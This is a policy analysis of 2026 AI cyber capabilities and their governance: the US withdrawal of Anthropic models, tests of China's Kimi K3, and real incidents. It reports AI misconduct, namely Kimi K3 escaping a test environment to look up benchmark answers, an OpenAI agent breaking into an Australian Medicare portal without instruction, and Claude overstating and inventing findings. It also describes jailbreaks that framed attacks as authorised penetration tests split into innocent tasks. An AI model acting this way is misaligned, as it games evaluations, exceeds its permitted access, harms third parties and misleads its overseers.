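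The signatories were largely right that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon and the government had the report and could have checked the result themselves.

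"Not uniquely good" is wrong as a description of the underlying model. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was already far ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting browser flaws, and Anthropic ranks Mythos 5 above every other model. The company claimed both that it had built the world's best hacking model and that the public version offered attackers nothing special. Both claims can be true only as long as the safeguards hold. As of June, nobody had shown that they could break the safeguards widely enough to reach the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

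A blogger who had doubted the claims about Mythos from the start complained in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse* that many of the signatories had argued the opposite for money nine weeks earlier. This is a good reason not to rely on their opinion of the models, but it doesn't affect the comparison with other models, which anyone with Amazon's report could repeat.

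The mix of adversaries and defenders who lost access was different for each model. Mythos 5 had gone only to selected partners who were using it to find and repair flaws, so nearly everyone who lost it was a defender. The ban could prevent misuse only by one of those partners or a spy on its staff. Allied governments and parts of the NSA also lost access. Commerce seems to have recognised the problem, because it restored American infrastructure operators' access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, before the public regained access to the safer one.

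Fable 5 had many more users, probably including some criminals and foreign intelligence officers. They lost access for less than three weeks and could use GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model in the meantime. The directive didn't cover American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

Stamos was more worried about the precedent. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). If a government can recall a model for finding flaws, developers will make their models worse at finding them, including for defenders. The new classifier is some evidence of this, since it blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers.

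The public evidence does not justify either withdrawal. The help Fable 5 gave was available elsewhere, and withdrawing Mythos 5 mainly hurt defenders. The government may have had secret evidence of something worse, but the technical fix made before the controls were lifted was a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique, which suggests that this technique was its main concern. A proven universal jailbreak would have been a much stronger reason for withdrawal, since many attackers could then have used abilities that no other model offered.

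The weak evidence led some people to suspect retaliation. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later, it asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back a model too.

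### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had shown officials the model beforehand and was limiting the release "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement on social media as "Bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

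OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, as Trump had ordered, but declined to publish it. Senators wrote to ask for details. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question particularly matters to AISI because it often tests American models before their release.

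There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Developers could train their models to do badly on a published list of test tasks, and a list of the abilities that alarm the NSA would help attackers. These reasons don't apply to procedural rules, such as how long a review may take, who decides, and how a company can challenge the decision.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But he argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He repeated the charge in the title of his October Lawfare article. The government intervened in three ways.

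| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement | Asked for a limited release | Invites developers to submit models |
| When | Three days after release | Before general release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Basis | Export control law | A request | Executive order |
| How wider release followed | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June | The administration gave its approval in July | Not public |

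Only Anthropic faced a legal requirement, so Conner's argument depends on the claim that the government's treatment of Anthropic frightened the other companies into agreeing to what it asked. The timing fits, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the directive, and Altman's message makes clear that the company would have preferred not to. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had already restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders in May, before the directive.

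Conner also considers the directive a stark contradiction of the executive order. It contradicted the order's spirit but probably not its wording, because Trump's disclaimer of licensing covered only the testing section and Lutnick relied on other laws. The government can therefore promise never to require a licence under its testing framework and still use export law against a developer that declines to take part.

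A Just Security essay published before the directive predicted that the courts would quickly stop any licensing scheme without a plausible basis in statute. They might have done so here, because export law fits remote access poorly. But a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic needed its main product back within weeks, so it complied and negotiated, as most companies in its position would. A threat with a doubtful legal basis can still work if a company would lose more by waiting for a ruling than by complying.

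The arrangement lacks most of the safeguards that make licensing tolerable for companies. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, gives reasons when it refuses and lets the applicant appeal. Anthropic got a letter that didn't explain the technical problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government had acted arbitrarily and only after the model was on sale. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to favour companies his family has invested in. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the rules are secret.

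Few of these critics object to the government having the power to restrict models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay shortly before the directive that the government should be able to block a model when independent assessment finds the risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Conner likewise wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. They disagree with the administration mainly about who should set the rules and whether the rules should be public.

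"De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and July, when two of the leading American developers could offer their newest models to the public only after officials agreed. It is less clear whether the term fits the months since. That depends on whether a company can, in practice, decline a review without consequences such as another letter from Commerce, regardless of the framework's wording.

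Even a strict licensing system would have reached only developers that Washington can pressure. The August framework leaves out open models, which include the most advanced Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases could let Chinese rivals win foreign markets. Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled, but it has no such power over an open Chinese model.

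## American and British tests of China's Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Once the weights were public, no government would be able to withdraw K3 as Commerce had withdrawn Fable 5. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. They found that K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. They also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

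### How the agencies tested K3

American developers often give AISI access to models with their filters off, but governments can't count on a Chinese company to do the same. If they use the company's public service, they have to send it their test questions, and the company can change the model without telling them. Once the weights are public, a government can run the model on its own computers as often as it likes and retrain it to remove refusals, so in this respect an open Chinese model is easier to examine than a closed American one.

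CAISI and AISI published too early to benefit from this. They ran only a selection of tests because of K3's hosting arrangements, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit for each. The agencies also gave K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

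| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, calls the 32.2% K3's "overall score", but the figure covers only ExploitBench. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades 16 capabilities, starting with reaching the faulty code. A model therefore earns marks for an unfinished exploit, and the score does not mean that K3 exploited a third of the flaws. K3 never achieved the last capability, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Few models had at the time, and even GPT-5.5 had done so only rarely.

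CAISI also places models on a single scale of hacking skill, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 91%. K3's position is less certain than the others' because CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone.

K3 completed The Last Ones, a range with no defenders, once in ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. But attackers can retry cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. If K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

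K3's average of 17 steps also falls between those of Opus 4.6 (16), which Anthropic released in February, and Mythos Preview (22), which it announced in April. This puts K3 about three to five months behind the American frontier at the time on this test.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern in a copy of K3 that the company tested separately. By the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had completed any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real targets, K3 made progress but completed none of them.

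### What the agencies may get wrong or want to stress

CAISI has a stake in the result. Its tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems", and it describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips to China. The department has reason to stress both a large American lead, which suggests that the chip controls work and that foreign customers should buy American models, and the danger of a Chinese model, which would justify restrictions. The assessment supports both messages. Its results are still fairly credible, since AISI has no reason to promote American industry and anyone can repeat the ExploitBench part.

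Technical errors are more likely than deliberate bias. Testers who have spent months learning to get the best out of Claude and GPT may get less out of an unfamiliar model. AISI concedes that its tests of open models probably underestimate them slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities. Cheating could instead inflate a score. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

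The choice of comparison probably matters more than either problem. The agencies disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the 76.2% describes models in a form the public can't use. A criminal has to choose between K3, which will attempt an attack, and a more skilled American model that refuses most such requests, so K3 could be more useful despite its lower score. To find out, the agencies would have to test the American models again with their safeguards on.

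### What open weights change

Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model can leave out its developer's filters and monitoring. Developers can also train a model to refuse requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers succeeded by asking again a few times. CAISI likewise warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. Moonshot cannot fix newly discovered weaknesses in copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

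K3's size makes misuse somewhat harder. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even if compressed to half a byte each. Home computers have far less, so most people who want K3 will have to rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor them and cut them off. But intelligence services and rich gangs can get their own hardware, and a customer banned by one host can look for another.

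Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to a foreign company, and no government can switch the model off. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off a hacking attempt by OpenAI's models in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How much time defenders have

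AISI estimated in July that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. When a closed model shows a new hacking skill, defenders can therefore expect to have roughly that long to prepare before attackers have a similar model without working safeguards. CAISI (2026) separately judged GLM-5.2's hacking skill to be level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

If the lag holds, an open model as skilled as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. Open equivalents of Mythos 5, released in June, would follow between October 2026 and January 2027, and equivalents of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. These dates are rough, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would make the same large jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

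Defenders have to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them before a comparable open model appears. Suppose a company that makes hospital software gets a new closed model on the day of its release. It takes two months to search its code and six weeks to write and test fixes, and hospitals take another two months to install them, for a total of five and a half months. With a lag of seven months between the closed and open models, the hospitals finish six weeks before the open model appears, but with a lag of four months, attackers have that model for six weeks while some hospitals are still exposed. A company outside a restricted programme such as Glasswing starts later and has less time. Even seven months was too short for much open-source software, which still had a backlog of unfixed flaws from Mythos Preview in November.

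A model only a few months behind the leaders can be much less skilled, because the leading models improve so fast. AISI estimates that their time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind has a time horizon between about a third and just over half as long as the leader's. This helps explain how the agencies could place K3 "significantly below" the best American models when it was only months behind them.

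### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, and its weights became public in November. The company had tried to make the model worse at hacking before anyone could download it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing practice tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

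Moonshot's own test of exploit writing uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the original K3 solved 33.3%.

K3's similar scores on this test and ExploitBench are a coincidence. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks and on none of ExploitBench's, so Moonshot's test must be easier in some respects. K3.1 Pro's 81% therefore doesn't show that it had overtaken the American models that averaged 76.2% in July.

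Removing the material made little difference. It lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, a sixth of the roughly 57 points the model would otherwise have gained over K3. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, of which the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have solved 19 and the released version 17. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. A small effect would also make sense if hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview.

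Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company considered K3.1 Pro acceptable because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the permitted level of capability rises whenever an American company releases a stronger model, even if that model has safeguards and Moonshot's does not. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, also worried about misuse and delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

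Removing training material should be a longer-lasting safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill instead of unlocking one it already has. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do that, and the 90.5% version shows that the model can learn from the material. Most criminals lack the hardware and expertise to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters, but a foreign intelligence service could do it. If anyone published a retrained copy, the removal would no longer protect against people who downloaded it.

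An attacker might not need to retrain the model. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens of text at once, so a user could give it reference material on the techniques it had missed. Moonshot's comparison of the two versions doesn't measure how much effort it would take to restore the lost skill, which defenders would need to know before relying on its removal.

### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

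In July Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, alleged that Moonshot had used distillation to copy abilities from Fable 5 into K3. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration could impose sanctions if it found foreign models "stealing from US companies". Stanciuc (2026), in *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*, reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, disagreed with the alarm over Chinese models. Huang told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

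Sanctions could make Moonshot's next model harder to fund by cutting the company off from American customers and suppliers, but they would not affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

Chinese state media rejected the accusation. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) called such claims "groundless". It quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, who thought sanctions threats would complicate technological cooperation without making the United States more competitive. He discussed American motives but didn't address whether Moonshot had used Fable's answers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the later model's progress to a large increase in the computing power used in the final stages of training.

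The American government set out its accusation more fully in September. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuses six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional bans, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

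The advisory says Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but its passage on Moonshot includes no records outsiders could check. The agencies may have good secret evidence, such as account logs from Anthropic. But they were careless with at least one date. The advisory says DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

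The dates also limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days to collect answers before it released K3. Automated accounts can collect many answers in that time, but they would have arrived too late for anything except the last stage of training. The advisory also lists older Claude and GPT models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

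None of this shows that distillation passed on hacking skill. The agencies accuse Moonshot of copying abilities such as software engineering and mathematics, but not hacking. The Decoder suggested that K3 did poorly on ExploitBench because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would leave few such answers to copy. That is plausible, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is evidence against it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model released six months earlier in general ability and one released four months earlier in hacking. If filters had kept hacking skill out of distilled models, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind in hacking than in general ability, assuming that Z.ai distilled American models as heavily as the advisory alleges.

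Distillation may still have helped indirectly. A model that learns programming from Claude's answers may become better at finding and exploiting flaws even if none of those answers mentions hacking. K3.1 Pro could still write exploits after Moonshot had removed the security material, which is consistent with this. Only Moonshot has the training data needed to measure the effect, which would require training K3 with and without the American models' answers and comparing the two versions on ExploitBench.

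## Attacks in which AI models were used

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. It was the first publicly reported campaign in which a model did most of the hacking. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had told it to attack anything. In October, thieves hijacked an AI tool as part of a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. These incidents had real victims, unlike tests on simulated networks, but it is much harder to determine how much the model contributed.

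### The Claude espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful break-ins, but the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

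The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to split each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. People chose the targets. Claude then explored the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It waited for human approval at a few points, such as before exploiting a flaw or copying data out.

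Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spent five to 20 minutes on review. The person's share of the total time in these examples was about 1–14%. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured work across the whole campaign, and "tactical" work presumably excludes building the framework, which needed skilled people. Taken at face value, the estimate means that the same staff could attempt five to ten times as many intrusions as before, though the number of successful intrusions wouldn't necessarily rise as much.

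Claude also made mistakes that a human hacker probably wouldn't. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that same month, could reliably do only cyber tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes, which also suggests that Claude still needed supervision.

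Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines or digital fingerprints of their files, which other organisations could look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, made this complaint and pointed out that defenders could already detect the techniques described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. The report also doesn't name any victims or explain why Anthropic blamed China.

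The missing indicators would have done little to prove Claude's role, because the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces. The best evidence of what Claude did is in Anthropic's own logs, which the company could have let an independent investigator read. Anthropic's published claim that the speed of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model" is also weak. The peak rate of several operations a second rules out a person typing, but not ordinary scanning software, which can work much faster.

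China routinely rejects such accusations. *美财长发癫* (2026), an article from the nationalist Chinese news site 观察者网, repeats the Foreign Ministry's standing position that China opposes hacking, combats it by law and objects to false information spread for political purposes. China gives this reply whatever the accusation, so the reply is weak evidence about any particular one.

A later attack makes Anthropic's account more believable. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how attackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government over four days in early July 2026. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records before turning towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the work an authorised penetration test, much as the group using Claude had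 done. Dream, an Israeli security company, uncovered the operation, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government agencies. The attack largely answers the objection that models cannot do such work for attackers, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentages.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The theft was the biggest in cryptocurrency history and took only minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea. It identified the thieves as the hacking group TraderTraitor and published a list of cryptocurrency addresses holding the stolen funds, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves spent days moving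 the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions.

Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Stone (2026) explains in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* that TraderTraitor usually gets in by posing as a recruiter and sending a programmer a coding test containing malware. In November, Futurism reported that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

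The tool belonged to Binance. A company's AI tool needs access to the company's systems to be useful, so an attacker who controls it can use that access too, as they could with a hijacked staff account.

Thieves don't need such a tool to rob an exchange. In February 2025 TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after getting into a software developer's computer. The Binance theft was about four times as large, but the size of a theft depends mostly on how much money the thieves can reach. The Binance thieves may also have used AI of their own. A model can write a recruiter's messages or invent a convincing company in minutes, which would make months of sham interviews less work. Binance's investigators would find little evidence of this, because it would have happened on the thieves' own computers.

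Restrictions on the most capable models would probably have made little difference to Binance. The group had stolen a huge sum before models like Mythos existed, and this time it could misuse a tool that its victim had chosen to install. The ordinary remedy is to limit what each employee and program can access, and to treat AI tools like any other account that a thief might take over.

### The Medicare breach

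In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

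The Australian government revealed in September that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. It also reached three other Australian government systems, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

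OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government about the breach. It seems not to have known about it for about the first 55 days. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while searching billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI waited another 29 days to report it. OpenAI says it wanted to give a full account once its investigation was complete, and concedes that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

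On 10 September OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, adds that the agency didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

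Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's Sam Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). That criticism is fair for the 29 days, but the first 55 are arguably more worrying because OpenAI had a record of its agent breaking into a government website and hadn't noticed.

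The breach is good evidence that an agent can find and use a real flaw that no tester planted, on a live government system, without a human hacker's help. It is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform against a well-defended network, since the portal was a public statistics service. It also does not show how often agents do this. OpenAI found the incident among billions of runs, so agents may behave this way very rarely, but a company with billions of runs will still have incidents.

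### How common AI-assisted attacks are

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks that used AI models. The NCSC reported a rise in November, but from an unknown starting point, so that rise doesn't show how common these attacks are. The American government seems to lack a reliable count too. On 12 November President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get important industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026).

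AI companies can count only the misuse they detect. The malware library Malpedia lists one group for Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign and 37 for the company's general report on misuse in September 2026. The 2025 group was therefore one of many, but the two counts can't show a trend, because the first report covered a single operation. Anthropic's general reports have covered fraud as well as hacking. A company that improves its monitoring will also report more groups even if misuse stays the same.

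According to Lee, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and to write malware. TeamT5 compared the same groups before and after they adopted AI, which few other sources do. But the groups may have had other reasons to attack more, and more attempts don't necessarily mean more break-ins.

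National totals of intrusion attempts are less useful. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, an increase of about 10%. Automated scanning probably accounts for most of these attempts. If a group used AI to increase its careful intrusions from 100 to 200 a year, the total would not visibly change, even though the effect on Taiwan would be serious.

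### Bessent's claim about Chinese models

On 12 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that Chinese AI models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. He gave the example of the hacking of refrigerators in French grocery stores. "That was a Chinese model, probably the worst of all worlds," he said, because Iranians had used it. There is good evidence that hackers use Chinese models, but there was no published evidence for his claim about the refrigerators.

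In October hackers sabotaged refrigeration at about 700 French stores, spoiling large amounts of food and causing at least 15 fires, according to Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*. A second wave in early November hit at least 11 European countries and three sites of France's national blood service. On 9 November French authorities blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the October attacks, citing traces of Farsi text and links to the unit's known tools and infrastructure. Martin mentions no AI model in describing the authorities' five-page report. Iran's foreign minister denied responsibility and mocked France for being unable to manage its refrigerators.

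Hackers could have done this without AI. The French security company Sekoia counted about 1,700 refrigeration systems in France that anyone could reach from the internet, most of them running outdated software with known flaws. IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026) concludes from this that the main problem was the systems' exposure rather than the attackers' sophistication. The same Iranian unit had broken into industrial controllers at an American water utility in 2023. A model could still have helped find targets quickly or write code. Sekoia did catch attackers using a new exploit for these systems, but nothing published shows that a model wrote it.

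China's response focused on the missing evidence. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor who questioned the basis of the accusation and saw it as a pretext for restricting Chinese technology. *污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (2026), from China's official science newspaper, 科技日报, calls the claim baseless slander. China is right that Bessent gave no evidence, but the claim could still be true. American intelligence may have intercepted messages or examined a hacker's computer. But Bessent had threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions in July, so he also had a reason to overstate weak information.

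TeamT5's findings support the general claim, and its chief analyst told Bloomberg that DeepSeek was "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". Earlier evidence came from Ukraine's national computer emergency team, which in July 2025 reported malicious software that got its commands from Qwen, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to Russian military hackers. Neither case implicates the companies that made the models, since anyone can use an open model. A Russian group's use of Qwen does not show Chinese involvement, just as the Chinese group's use of Claude does not show American involvement.

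### How AI complicates attribution

Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as reusing code, renting machines from the same suppliers, writing comments in their own language and working regular hours. Models weaken several of these clues because they can write new code for every victim, in faultless English, at any hour. Attackers can also use a model to plant false clues, such as comments in Farsi to make a group look Iranian. The remaining clues are harder to fake. An attack still needs machines, a motive and often a way to collect money.

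The recent cases suggest that AI hasn't made attribution impossible. The FBI named North Korea two days after the Binance theft, helped by a public record of where the money went. France took four weeks to name an Iranian unit. Neither government had to say what, if anything, an AI model had contributed.

| Incident | Who was responsible, according to whom | Public evidence of who did it | The model and its role |
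|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's word | Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Suspected Chinese hackers; Taiwan's digital ministry named nobody | Dream's analysis of the attack | Unknown model, nearly autonomous according to Dream |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to France | Farsi text, tools and infrastructure | A Chinese model, according to Bessent, who published no evidence |
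| Binance, October 2026 | North Korea, according to the FBI | Cryptocurrency addresses | Binance's own AI tool, which the thieves hijacked |
| Medicare, June 2026 | OpenAI's agent, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's admission | An internal OpenAI agent acted alone |

Finding out which model attackers used, and how much of the work it did, is often harder than finding the attackers. The developer of a closed model keeps a record of what its customers ask, which is how Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work. When attackers run a downloaded model, the record stays on their own computers. Dream described the attackers' software in Taiwan in some detail but couldn't determine which model it used. A hacker who wants to avoid leaving a record with a developer therefore has good reason to choose an open model, even a less capable one.

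Uneven reporting also distorts what the public knows about these attacks. Lee points out that the companies that make Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of them. Claude is prominent in the public record partly because Anthropic looked for misuse and published what it found. A government that judged models by the number of known attacks would penalize the developers that report them.

The Medicare breach also raises the question of whether anyone intended the attack. If Services Australia had discovered the intrusion first, it would probably have suspected a criminal or a foreign spy. Such a mistake could be dangerous between rival governments. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Chinese investigators would find an intrusion from American machines and have little reason to believe it was an accident. The "notification mechanism"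 described in the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) might help in such a case, but only after the company had noticed what its agent had done.

### Measuring uplift from real attacks

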